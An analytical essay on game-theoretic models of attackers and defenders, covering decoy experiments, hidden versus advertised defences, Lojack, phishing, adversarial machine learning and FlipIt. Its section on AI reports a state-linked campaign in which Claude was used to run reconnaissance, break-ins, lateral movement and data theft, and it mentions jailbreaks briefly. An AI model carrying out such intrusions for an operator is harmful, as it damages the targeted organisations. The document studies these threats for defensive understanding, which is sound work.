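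The share of flaws exploited by the day of publication has no clear trend. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) puts it at 23.6% in 2024 and 29.0% in 2025, and it then fell back to 23.4%. The publication date is also an imperfect measure of when attackers could have learned of a flaw, as Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine. The list counts each flaw once, at its first known use, so it doesn't measure how many attacks each one led to. If attackers used a new exploit on three victims and a ten-year-old one on three million, each flaw would still count once. The figures are therefore consistent with mass attackers who rarely update their tools.

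### Professional testers among decoys

Experiments can show how attackers respond when the defence changes, which incident reports can't. The largest experiment with professionals is *The Tularosa Study*, for which Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues recruited more than 130 people whose job is to break into networks with the owner's permission. Each worked alone on a copy of the same simulated company network, which had 50 real machines. For some participants, the researchers added 50 decoys that looked almost the same as real machines in a scan but could not be broken into. They also warned some participants, but not others, that "there may be deception on the network". This gave four groups, including one that was warned even though its network had no decoys.

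The researchers presented the first results in 2019. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) then analysed keystrokes, network traffic and written reports from the first day for 123 of the participants. The last two columns of the table are averages per person.

| Group | Participants | Successful exploits reported | Detected attempts to use one well-known exploit on real machines |
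|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, false warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Participants made significantly less progress on networks with decoys, by both measures. The false warning had no statistically significant effect, although a few people blamed their failures on it. One complained that the network "was filled with deception" when it contained none.

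The experiment can't show whether attackers choose to study defences, because the instructions told everyone to explore the network and report what they found, but it gives much better evidence about whether they learn anything accurate. Everyone on a network with decoys set off at least one decoy alarm before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. Only one participant correctly identified any of the decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. Still, on a scale from 1 (definitely no deception) to 5 (definitely deception), participants with decoys gave an average rating of 3.60, compared with 2.19 for those without. So these professionals could often tell what kind of defence they faced, but not where it was. The standard Stackelberg attacker doesn't know the actual deployment either, but does know the exact probabilities, whereas these participants had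 only a vague suspicion.

The participants also changed their behaviour when they learned about the defence, though not in the way a best-response model would predict. Among participants who faced decoys, those who had been warned first touched one after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warning led them to look for the deception. One participant wrote that they had wasted a lot of time looking for it. The warned participants also aimed one common attack tool at twice as many decoys (3.4 against 1.7).

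Other results could mean that the warning helped participants avoid traps. Only 11 of the warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the unwarned ones. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues reject this explanation because the warned participants kept setting off other alarms all day. They take the lower number as a sign that the warned participants made less progress. But they also treat faster contact with decoys as a success for the defence, and slower contact would have counted as a useful delay. Almost any change in behaviour would therefore support their hypothesis, so the test isn't strict. They also made many comparisons and left out those that were not significant, so a few of the reported differences may be due to chance. The main effect of the decoys is more convincing because it appears at several stages of the attack.

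These results may not apply to criminals. The participants had one day per network, while more than half said that their usual jobs take a week or longer. They normally work in teams. They also had nothing to lose by setting off an alarm. A real intruder who suspects a trap may leave, and the experiment could not record that choice.

Newer experiments give people more time but have far fewer participants. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes three rounds between July 2024 and March 2025, in which hackers spent two days trying to steal data from a simulated small business. The rounds had 19, 20 and 22 participants. The second round was the control, and the third included cues designed to exploit attackers' mental biases. In the second round, 238 people expressed interest and 20 finished. With groups this small, researchers can detect only large differences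 in behaviour.

### What AI changes

Attackers now use AI tools at every stage, including reconnaissance. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published some of the most detailed figures. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 84.4% had used Claude for something connected with evading defences, and 69% to develop tools.

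Such users clearly expect defences and prepare for them in advance. Like the espionage groups that favour routers, they show knowledge of common defences, not of a particular victim's. Far fewer users asked for help with decisions inside a live network, where an attacker has to react to what is there. Only 6.5%, for example, used Claude to move from one machine to another. That may be changing. Between the first and second halves of the year, activity aimed at finding out which accounts exist on a target system rose by 8.9%, while tool development fell by 12%. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so it is not a random sample even of criminals who use Claude.

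In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports roughly 30 targets and a handful of confirmed successes. Guru and colleagues explain that the group used Claude to carry out the attacks, not just to give advice. Claude did the reconnaissance, broke in, moved through the networks and extracted data, choosing its next steps along the way. The software was examining defences and acting on what it found, against several organisations at once.

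In theory, AI could make attackers either more observant or less selective. In the models where each observation has a cost, attackers do more reconnaissance when that cost falls. But AI also makes attacks cheaper. In the earlier example, the exploit worth $20,000 was not worth developing for $30,000, but it would be if AI cut the cost to $10,000. Allodi and colleagues note that as the cost of a new exploit approaches zero, their work-averse attacker becomes the all-powerful attacker of traditional security models, who may use any flaw at any time.

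So far, the evidence that AI makes reconnaissance easier is stronger than the evidence that it makes attackers less selective. Mandiant reports that attackers are using AI to speed up reconnaissance, and the espionage campaign shows that a group can leave most of the work to software. Its 30 or so targets included governments and critical infrastructure, which suggests that the group still chose its victims. Verizon says that AI has helped attackers cut the time they need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. That speed does not seem typical, because Garrity finds no large rise in the number of flaws exploited within weeks of publication. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws had grown sharply. Of 1,061 flaws found with the help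 of AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for flaws in general.

These figures are already dated. Verizon's cover 2025 and Garrity's stop in June 2026, while AI models have continued to improve quickly. Kutscher did not regard 2025 as the year when AI became the direct cause of breaches, but that judgement may not hold for 2026. Mass attackers now ignore individual defences largely because studying thousands of victims would take too much work. If software keeps reducing that work, they may also start to study defences before they strike.

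## When is a defender better off hiding or disguising its defences?

An organisation can often choose how much of its defence an attacker sees. For example, it can put up a sign about its alarm or say nothing, and publish its security policy or keep it internal. Visible protection may persuade an attacker to give up or go elsewhere, while hidden protection can catch an attacker who didn't expect it and leave attackers unsure which targets are safe to hit.

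### When it pays to advertise

Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, let the attacker choose how much effort to put into an attack, not just whether to attack. If the defender strengthens its defences, the attacker may try harder to make up for the lower chance of success, or may decide the attack is no longer worth the effort.

One of their examples shows both. If the attacker spends effort a on a target and the defender spends d, the attack does damage with probability

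P = a / (10(a + d + c)),

where c is the security the target has before anyone spends money on it. The attacker gains u from the damage and pays 1 for each unit of effort, so the best effort is

a = √(u(d + c)/10) − (d + c),

or zero if this is negative. With c = 1 and u = 160, the formula gives these results:

| Defender's spending | Attacker's effort | Chance of damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7.5% |
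| 3 | 4 | 5% |
| 8 | 3 | 2.5% |
| 15 | 0 | 0% |

The defender's first three units of spending lead the attacker to put in more effort, although the chance of damage still falls. With further spending the attacker's effort declines, and 15 units deter the attack.

Zhuang and Bier prove that the defender does at least as well by advertising its spending as by keeping it secret, provided the attacker has only one best response to the amount the defender would spend in secret. As with mixed commitments, this is because a defender who advertises can always choose that same amount.

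How much a defender should spend can depend on whether the attacker can see the spending. Suppose damage would cost the defender 320. If the spending is hidden, the defender spends about 6.1 in equilibrium and the attacks continue, so its total cost, including expected damage, is about 16.8. If the spending is visible, the defender should spend 15, which ends the attacks and lowers the total cost to 15. If damage would cost only 80, the defender would spend about 0.8 when its spending is hidden, but should spend nothing when it is visible, because the extra effort it provoked from the attacker would cancel the benefit. Visibility lowers this defender's total cost only slightly, from 6.1 to 6.0.

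Wu and Amin (2018), in *Securing Infrastructure Facilities*, work out when the defender strictly gains from being seen. Take the simplest case of their model, with a single facility. Damage to it costs the operator G and is worth G to the attacker, who pays p_a to attack. Full-time security costs p_d and always works. If the operator secures the facility with probability ρ, an attack gains (1 − ρ)G − p_a on average, so it stops being worthwhile when

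ρ ≥ (G − p_a) / G.

With G = 10 and p_a = 4, the operator has to secure the facility 60% of the time. Its expected cost depends on the price of security and on whether the attacker can see the probability:

| Price of full-time security | Expected cost if the attacker can't observe | Expected cost if the attacker can observe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 12 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |

At a price of 5, the operator secures the facility 60% of the time in both games. If the attacker can't observe this, attacks still happen half the time, because an operator who expected no attacks would stop paying for security. If the operator visibly commits to securing the facility 60% of the time, or slightly more, the attacks stop.

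At a price of 12, security is a bad purchase in secret, since it costs more than the damage it prevents. The operator therefore leaves the facility open and loses 10. In public, the same security is worth buying, because 60% coverage costs 7.2 and deters the attack. At a price of 20, even deterrence costs more than the damage. The first-mover advantage disappears when the price exceeds

G² / (G − p_a),

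which is about 16.7 here. With several facilities, the operator has to secure every one that is worth attacking, each at its own threshold, to deter attacks altogether.

### When the two sides know less about each other

These gains depend on knowing what the attacker wants. Suppose damage to the facility is worth 16 to the attacker, but the operator still believes it is worth 10. The attacker now gains 0.4 × 16 − 4 = 2.4 on average by attacking, so 60% coverage no longer deters it. The operator's expected cost rises from 3 to 7, whereas securing the facility all the time would have cost only 5.

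*On the value of exposure and secrecy of defense system* (Nikoofal and Zhuang, 2015) studies a government that must choose whether to disclose its defences or keep them secret, without knowing exactly how a terrorist values the targets. Disclosure gives the government a considerable advantage only if the two sides value the targets similarly. When their valuations differ greatly, the advantage disappears and secrecy is the more robust choice.

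Nikoofal and Zhuang give two reasons for a government to keep its defences secret. If the terrorist values the targets much more than the government believes, a government that discloses its defences may waste money by over-investing in the high-value targets. If the terrorist values them much less, the government may suffer more damage because it left the low-value targets undefended. Under secrecy, the government defends every target in equilibrium, however much the valuations differ. Part of this robustness may come from spreading the defence more widely, which a government could also do in public.

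The attacker may also be uncertain about the defender, and strong protection can then reveal that something valuable is behind it. Baumann, Denter and Friehe analyse this problem for property owners. Suppose one of two neighbouring houses contains valuables worth 10 and the other valuables worth 2, and a burglar doesn't know which is which. An alarm halves the burglar's chance of success. Without alarms, the burglar picks a house at random, and the richer owner expects to lose 5. If only the richer owner installs a visible alarm, a burglar who understands why will choose that house, since half of 10 is more than 2, and the owner still expects to lose 5. A hidden alarm would reduce the expected loss to 2.5, as would visible alarms on both houses.

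In the numerical examples in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010), some defenders do best by keeping quiet or lying about their defences, even when telling the truth is cheapest. They do so to resemble defenders who interest attackers less, such as those with less valuable assets or better protection. This doesn't contradict Zhuang and Bier's theorem, because the 2010 model drops the theorem's assumption that the attacker already knows everything about the defender except its spending.

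### Hidden trackers and stolen cars

Some of the best evidence on hidden defences comes from Lojack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If the owner reports the car stolen, the police activate the transmitter remotely and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has one. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1997), Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt used Lojack's introduction in American cities to test the idea that hidden precautions may protect everyone, because criminals don't know whom to avoid. Visible precautions, such as deadbolts and barbed wire, may instead shift crime to people who lack them.

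Auto theft fell sharply in central cities after Lojack arrived, with one fewer theft a year for every three devices installed, according to a study summarised in NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). The summary reports that theft rates had fallen by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach since the system's introduction. Other crimes did not change appreciably, so car thieves don't seem to have switched to burglary or robbery. The declines in individual cities may partly reflect other changes, because nobody assigned Lojack to cities at random.

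A tracker helps its owner after a theft, but it doesn't make the owner's car any less likely to be stolen than the car next to it. The police recovered 95% of stolen cars with Lojack, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall, and the average loss per theft was about $1,000 instead of $4,000. If a car has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the tracker saves its owner an average of 0.02 × $3,000 = $60 a year. Each tracker also deters about one-third of a theft a year, which is worth about $1,300 to car owners in general. This rough calculation agrees with Ayres and Levitt's estimate that the owner and insurer receive less than 10% of the total benefit, which is why they think too few people buy the device.

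Trackers can have such a large effect even when few cars have one because professional thieves handle many cars. If 2% of cars have a tracker, a workshop that dismantles 100 stolen cars has an 87% chance of receiving at least one tracked car, and the signal can lead the police there. In Los Angeles alone, Lojack had led to the break-up of 53 such workshops.

The same device had a very different effect in Mexico, where thieves could tell which cars were likely to have it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, studied an agreement under which Ford installed Lojack in certain new models in four states and its dealers advertised which ones had it. Thefts of the equipped cars fell by about 55%, but thefts of cars without Lojack rose in neighbouring states, offsetting most of the reduction. The increase was especially large for the same Ford models, which dealers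 in those states sold without the tracker. Thefts did not change significantly for other cars in the Lojack states or for cars in distant states.

Ford paid for only the first year of the service. The share of equipped cars covered fell from 100% when new to 40% after three years, but the reduction in thefts stayed about the same. Gonzalez-Navarro concludes that a tracker may achieve its full deterrent effect with coverage below 40%. His data include only insured cars, but he found no sign that the programme changed how many owners bought insurance.

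An owner who cares only about their own car would therefore want thieves to know that it has a tracker, while a city would want them not to know which cars have one. American thieves knew that trackers were common enough to worry about but couldn't see which cars had one, much like an attacker who knows the coverage probabilities but not the result of the draw. The fall in thefts is evidence for hiding where a defence is, but little evidence for hiding that it exists, since Lojack could have caught thieves who had never heard of it but not deterred them.

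### Warnings that are only sometimes true

A defender can also reveal part of what it is doing. In *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Xu, Freeman and colleagues study a leader who commits to a mixed strategy and to a rule for sending messages about the action it has drawn. Their example is a company trying to keep a start-up out of its market, but the same numbers apply to a warehouse with one guard and two gates.

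A thief arrives at a warehouse's north gate with probability 0.55 or its south gate with probability 0.45, and can't switch gates. Breaking in gives the thief 2 at the north gate or 1 at the south gate if the guard is at the other gate, and −1 if the guard is at the same gate. Walking away gives the thief 0. The warehouse gets 1 if the thief walks away and 0 otherwise.

Without messages, the guard must be at the north gate at least two-thirds of the time to deter thieves there, and at the south gate at least half the time to deter them there. One guard can't do both, so the warehouse does best by deterring thieves at the north gate, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.55.

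Now suppose a screen at the north gate can display a warning that the guard is present. The warehouse tosses a coin to decide where to place the guard and uses the screen as follows.

1. If the guard is at the north gate, the screen always shows the warning.
2. If the guard is at the south gate, the screen shows the warning half the time.
3. The warning therefore appears 3/4 of the time, and it is true in 2/3 of those cases. A thief who sees it expects 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0 from breaking in, and walks away. (As before, a small adjustment would make this a strict preference.)
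4. A thief at the north gate who sees no warning knows that the guard is away and breaks in.
5. A thief at the south gate learns nothing from the screen, expects 0 from breaking in and walks away.

The warehouse now gets 0.55 × 3/4 + 0.45 = 0.8625. (Xu and colleagues give 0.875, which would be correct if the two kinds of follower were equally likely.)

The warehouse's payoff depends on how often it bluffs. If the warning appeared only when the guard was there, thieves at the north gate would leave half the time and the warehouse would get 0.725. Some bluffing improves on this, as long as enough of the warnings are true that thieves still heed them. But if the screen showed the warning all the time, thieves would learn nothing from it. The guard would be at the north gate half the time, so a thief there would expect 0.5 from breaking in, and the warehouse would get only 0.45.

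On any given night, the warehouse's owner would like to display the warning whether or not the guard is there. Xu and colleagues argue that concern for reputation can prevent this, but that again requires later thieves to find out how often earlier warnings were false. Messages have no value in zero-sum games, because any information in them can only help the attacker. They also don't help if the defender has to send the same message to every type of attacker.

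Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz find a similar limit on lying. In each period of their model, the defender chooses between short-lived protection, such as police patrols, and capital investment, which lasts into later periods. It then announces its choice truthfully, says nothing or lies. If the attacker learns at the start of the next period what the defence was, secrecy or deception can help the defender for only one period, because the attacker compares the defence with the announcement and works out what kind of defender it is facing. Deception can last longer when past defences stay hidden.

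Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has been running trials of deception tools such as honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract intruders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, 90% of organisations prefer not to advertise that they use such tools, despite evidence that attackers become less confident when they know the tools are in use. ITPro suggests that these organisations may be missing an opportunity, because attackers who believe decoys are in use waste time.

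Falsely claiming to have decoys may not work as well, since the false warning in the Tularosa experiment had no significant effect on the testers' progress. But the testers couldn't attack someone else instead, so the experiment may have missed some of the benefit of bluffing.

### Should an AI provider reveal that its model has a defence?

Developers of image-recognition models also have to decide whether to hide their defences. Attackers can make a model misclassify an image by making changes too small for people to notice. Developers can make their models more resistant to these altered images, which are called adversarial examples. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) examines whether a developer is better off concealing that it has done so.

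Fenaux and colleagues studied an attacker who can't inspect the provider's model and prepares the images on a substitute. The attacker must choose a substitute with or without a defence. They tested nine attacks across 181 models, 89 of them with defences, using two standard image collections. The table shows the average share of images that the target model got wrong.

| Provider's model | Attacker's substitute | CIFAR-10 images | ImageNet images |
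|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | No defence | 77.4% | 57.4% |
| No defence | Defence | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Defence | No defence | 14.8% | 30.0% |
| Defence | Defence | 20.4% | 32.3% |

Attackers did better when their substitute matched the provider's choice, so the provider has a reason to hide that choice. To measure the benefit, Fenaux and colleagues compared a simultaneous zero-sum game with one in which the attacker knows whether the model has a defence. On average, this knowledge raised the error rate by 0.46 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 points on ImageNet. It made no difference for four of the nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the knowledge raised the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

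They conclude that providers can gain by concealing their defences, but the measured gain is very small, and the averages in the table suggest why. On CIFAR-10, the provider is better off with a defence whichever substitute the attacker uses. The attacker can work this out, so the provider gains nothing by hiding its choice. On ImageNet, against an attacker who has prepared for a defence, a model without one has a slightly lower error rate (31.3%) than a model with one (32.3%). The provider could therefore benefit from occasionally leaving the defence out. Based on these averages, its best mixture uses the defence about 92% of the time and lowers the error rate from 32.3% to 32.2%.

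Hiding a defence helps more against attackers who guess badly. If an attacker wrongly assumes that the model has no defence, the error rate falls from 20.4% to 14.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.3% to 30.0% on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues point out that many researchers test attacks only with undefended substitutes, so this mistake may be common. But a provider can't rely on this mistake for long, because an attacker can try both defended and undefended substitutes. The defence itself lowers the error rate far more than hiding it does. On CIFAR-10, it cuts the rate from 77.4% to 20.4% even when the attacker always guesses correctly.

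### How long a secret lasts

Computer security experts often say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers assume they should hide their defences. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, reconciles the two views by asking how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

| | Disclosure helps defenders a lot | Disclosure helps defenders little |
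|---|---|---|
| Disclosure helps attackers little | Open source | Public domain |
| Disclosure helps attackers a lot | Information sharing | Military |

Publishing software code fits the open-source case if attackers already know its weaknesses and outside experts can help fix them. An army that published a map of its minefields would help its enemies and gain nothing, because it can tell its own soldiers privately. A newly discovered software flaw often belongs under information sharing, because thousands of administrators need to know about it and there may be no way to reach them all without also informing attackers.

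*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study of software flaws, confirms that disclosure can help attackers substantially. It compares flaws that became fully public with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure led to attacks that began earlier, spread faster and reached more targets. To decide whether disclosure was worthwhile, we would also need to know how much it helped defenders protect themselves.

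How long a secret stays useful depends on how quickly attackers learn it. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may well catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives or watches will walk around it next time and can tell others. Hiding a defence works best when attackers get only one attempt, learn little from it and can't share what they learn. On computer networks, attackers can usually try repeatedly with little effort or risk and post the results online.

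Suppose a program has 12 entry routes, and its designer puts traps on 11 of them that permanently disable the attacker's copy. An attacker with only one copy will probably fail, but one with plenty of copies can try the routes one by one, which takes 6.5 attempts on average and never more than 12. The designer could move the traps at random after every attempt, so that the attacker learns nothing from earlier failures. That would only roughly double the average, to 12 attempts, and the attacker would still have a 65% chance of getting in within the first 12.

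Surveillance is easier to keep secret than a trap. People who fall into a pit discover it, but they can walk past a hidden camera many times without noticing it. A sensor that only copies network traffic can also go unnoticed, as long as the company doesn't react in a way that reveals where the sensor is.

The first of two main objections to relying on secrecy is that it can fail suddenly. A wall that is slightly too low still stops some people, but a trap that depends on surprise may stop nobody once its location is posted online. If 100 employees know a secret and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that it leaks that year is about 63%. The company may not find out, and may keep relying on a defence that no longer works.

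The second objection is that secrecy prevents outsiders from testing the defence. Swire points to the RSA encryption method, whose design is public. People trust it in large part because it has withstood decades of attempts by experts to break it. A company that hides its design loses this help, and its own staff may miss weaknesses that a determined attacker would find. Swire also argues that monopolies and government agencies tend to keep more secret than is good for security, because they face less pressure to fix their mistakes.

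Both objections are much weaker for secrets that are easy to replace. After a leak, a company can change a password or its sensor positions within hours, and outsiders can test the rest of the system without knowing either. Kerckhoffs recommended designing ciphers this way, so that only the easily changed key had to stay secret. Replacing the design of a widely used product can take years, so a company that relies on the design's secrecy may have no defence ready when it leaks.

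## When should the attacker be modelled as the leader, or neither side?

An organisation chooses its walls, sensors and secrets before an attack, but it makes other decisions once the attack is under way. An employee decides whether to click a link in a new email, and a security team decides whether to disconnect a computer that has started sending out files. In these cases the attacker has already acted and the defender responds to what it can see, so the attacker is the leader.

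### Seeing the attack or only its probability

A defender who follows may see the attack itself or know only how likely it is. In the single-facility example from the previous section, damage costs the operator 10 and is worth 10 to the attacker, an attack costs the attacker 4, and security costs the operator 5 and always works.

Suppose the operator sees any attack coming in time to secure the facility. It will do so, because 5 is less than 10, and the attacker will lose 4. The attacker therefore stays away, and the operator loses nothing.

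Now suppose the operator knows how often the attacker strikes but must decide whether to secure the facility before it knows whether an attack is coming. Security is worthwhile only if the probability of an attack is at least 1/2. An attacker who could commit to attacking just under half the time would find the facility unsecured and gain about 1/2 × (10 − 4) = 3 on average.

| Who leads | What the follower sees | Operator's expected cost | Attacker's expected gain |
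|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Operator | Probability of security | 3 | 0 |
| Attacker | Probability of an attack | 5 | 3 |
| Attacker | The attack itself | 0 | 0 |

The attacker gains by leading only if the operator has to respond to the probability of an attack, and real attackers can rarely commit to a probability because nothing stops them from attacking more often once the facility is open. An operator who can see the actual attack does best by following, but only if there is time to respond. If security takes a week to install and the attack takes an hour, the operator has to decide beforehand.

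### Phishing

A phishing attacker sends a message to trick the recipient into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) models the attacker as the leader and the recipient as the follower. Both players use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

1. The attacker writes instructions for a language model, choosing a tone, a supposed sender, a request and a pretext to suit the target.
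2. The language model writes a message, and the attacker sends it.
3. The recipient reads the message, decides how to assess it (for example, by checking the sender's address and the urgency of the request) and then clicks or ignores it.

The recipient, unlike the follower in the standard security game, sees the actual message, but not the attacker's instructions or the probabilities of the other messages the language model could have written. The attacker therefore gains nothing by randomising, like a defender whose deployment is visible.

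A standard leader knows how the follower will respond, but Zhu's attacker has to guess. It might assume that the recipient reacts to deadlines, avoids unfamiliar links or obeys anything that mentions official policy. It picks the instructions that would work best if the guess were right, then revises the guess based on who clicks. In equilibrium, the instructions are the best ones given the guess, and no other guess the attacker considers fits the recipient's real behaviour better. However, the fit depends only on the messages the attacker sends. The guess may be badly wrong about messages the attacker never tries, so it can settle on a mediocre approach without discovering a better one.

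In Zhu's example, the target is a professor who has applied for a grant, and the message pretends to come from the funding agency. Zhu assumes that the language model writes this message 94% of the time and that the professor clicks on it 27% of the time, which gives the attacker a success rate of 0.94 × 0.27 ≈ 25.4%. The calculation leaves out the other 6% of messages. If the professor clicked on all of those, the rate would be 31.4%.

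Zhu applies the same order to jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a language model to break its rules. The user writes a prompt, and the model responds after receiving it.

Phishing differs from an ordinary Stackelberg game in that the recipient sees the message but doesn't know whether the sender is an attacker. Suppose the recipient gains 1 by clicking on a genuine message and loses 50 by clicking on a fake one. The recipient should click only if fewer than one in 51 such messages are fake. Attackers as a group would gain by keeping the share of fakes below this level, but each attacker has a reason to send more.

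### Which side wants to go first?

*Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) compares all three orders of play for a defender who faces both a terrorist and natural disasters. The two sides sometimes prefer the same order but often prefer opposite ones. A side whose unit cost is low enough relative to its opponent's wants to move first, because it can then deter the opponent completely. The deterred side gets nothing and would rather avoid that order.

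A model by Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, is simple enough to work through. In one of their examples, each attempt to break into a company's system succeeds with probability 0.75 if the company does nothing. Spending z on defence lowers this to

s = 0.75 / (z + 1).

An attacker who puts in effort y, roughly the number of attempts, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − s)ʸ. Each unit of effort lowers the attacker's payoff by 1. A break-in raises the attacker's payoff by 10 and lowers the company's by 10.

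Ebel and Mitra let the company move first. Once it spends about 6.9, an attack no longer pays and the attacker gives up. They study only this order, but the same formulas give the results for the other two:

| Order | Company's spending | Attacker's effort | Company's total expected cost | Attacker's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company first | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Simultaneous | 2.9 | 3.5 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
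| Attacker first | 2.4 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 1.9 |

As with the single facility, deterrence fails in the simultaneous game. When the attacker leads, it holds back because a greater effort would prompt the company to strengthen its defences. Both sides do better in this game than in either of the others. Of the other two, the company prefers the one where it leads, and the attacker prefers the simultaneous game. The attacker-first result is hard to achieve in practice, because the company would have to see the attacker's effort before spending anything, and the attacker would have to be unable to increase that effort afterwards.

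*Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment* (Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue, 2008) compares ordinary risk management, which many firms use, with a simultaneous game and a game in which the firm moves first. In ordinary risk management, the firm estimates how much effort hackers will make and treats the estimate as fixed, as it would the chance of a fire. The firm does best if it moves first. It does better in the simultaneous game than with risk management, unless its estimate is close enough to the hackers' actual effort. If the firm learns from past attacks, the difference between risk management and the game-theoretic approach shrinks over time.

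Ebel and Mitra's formulas suggest why a fixed estimate can sometimes beat the simultaneous game. A company that plans for an attacker effort of 0.5 spends about 1.2. If the attacker responds with an effort of 3.4, the company's total expected cost is 8.8. But a company that plans for an effort of 5 spends about 3.1, which discourages the attacker slightly and brings the total to 8.16, compared with 8.20 in the simultaneous game. Overestimating the threat moves the company's spending slightly closer to what it would have chosen as leader.

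Acting on an estimate of this kind can also make it wrong, as Bier, Cox and Azaiez (2009) explain in *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*. If an owner rates a facility as a likely target and guards it heavily, attackers go elsewhere.

Dimitri (2020), in *Skills, Efficiency, and Timing in a Simple Attack and Defense Model*, finds that the choice of timing depends mostly on the two sides' relative efficiency, not on their skills. When a lone attacker moves first against several defenders, the defenders gain a strategic advantage only if they decide jointly how much to arm, according to *Alliances and strategic advantage in contests* (2025). Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi (2010), in *Endogenous Timing in General Rent-Seeking and Conflict Models*, add a stage before the contest in which both sides decide when to act, and show that they may end up moving simultaneously.

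### Preparing, suffering an attack and recovering

A defender often moves both before and after the attack. In a defender-attacker-defender model, the defender prepares, the attacker sees the preparations and attacks, and the defender sees the damage and responds. If C(x, y, z) is the defender's loss after preparation x, attack y and response z, the defender's problem in the zero-sum version is

min over x of [ max over y of ( min over z of C(x, y, z) ) ].

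The defender starts from the last stage, working out its best response for each possible preparation and attack. This shows which attack would do the most damage after each preparation, and the defender chooses the preparation that limits this damage most. Ebel and Mitra mention work by Brown and colleagues on models with two and three such stages.

Leaving out the last stage can lead the defender to protect the wrong thing. Suppose a company can protect either its online shop or its payroll system, and an attacker will disable one of them. Disabling the shop causes a loss of 10, but the company can reduce this to 2 by switching customers to a spare server after the attack. Disabling the payroll system causes a loss of 6, and there is no quick replacement.

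| System protected in advance | Attacker's target | Loss without recovery | Loss after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Payroll | 6 | 6 |
| Payroll | Shop | 10 | 2 |

In a two-stage model without recovery, the company should protect the shop. If the model includes the spare server, the company should protect the payroll system instead. This advice depends on the spare server surviving the attack, and some ransomware groups find and delete backups to stop the defender from recovering, which is its last move in the model.

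### FlipIt, where neither side sees the other move

A company may reset a password without knowing that someone has stolen it, and a thief may steal it again without knowing when the next reset will come. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, model this as a game in which two players compete for control of a resource, such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any moment by paying a fixed cost. Neither sees the other's moves, and in the basic game a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each player's long-run payoff is

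share of time in control − cost per move × moves per unit of time.

Suppose a reset costs the company as much as losing control for one day, and a theft costs the attacker the equivalent of four days in control. The company resets the password every ten days and the attacker steals it every 20 days, each starting at a random time. The attacker then moves in half of the ten-day intervals and, when it does, keeps control for half of the interval on average. It is therefore in control 25% of the time, and the payoffs are

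- 0.75 − 1/10 = 0.65 for the company, and
- 0.25 − 4/20 = 0.05 for the attacker.

Van Dijk and colleagues also find the equilibrium for players who move at regular intervals. If the company's cost k₀ is lower than the attacker's cost k₁, the company moves every 2k₁ days and the attacker every 2k₁²/k₀ days. With costs of 1 and 4, the intervals are 8 and 32 days. The company's payoff is 0.75 and the attacker's is 0.

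Neither side leads here, because each chooses how often to move without observing the other's choice. The company can become the leader by committing to a faster schedule and letting the attacker know how often it resets the password. With a reset every seven days, an attacker who doesn't know the exact dates keeps each stolen password for at most 3.5 days on average, which is less than the four days needed to break even. The attacker stops attacking, and the company's payoff rises to 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86.

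This works only if the attacker knows how often the resets happen but not when. But an attacker can often detect a reset because the stolen password stops working. It can then steal the new password at once and keep it for almost seven days. To make this unprofitable, the company would have to reset the password more often than every four days, for a payoff of just under 0.75. Or it could randomise the intervals so that knowing the date of the last reset doesn't help the attacker predict the next one.

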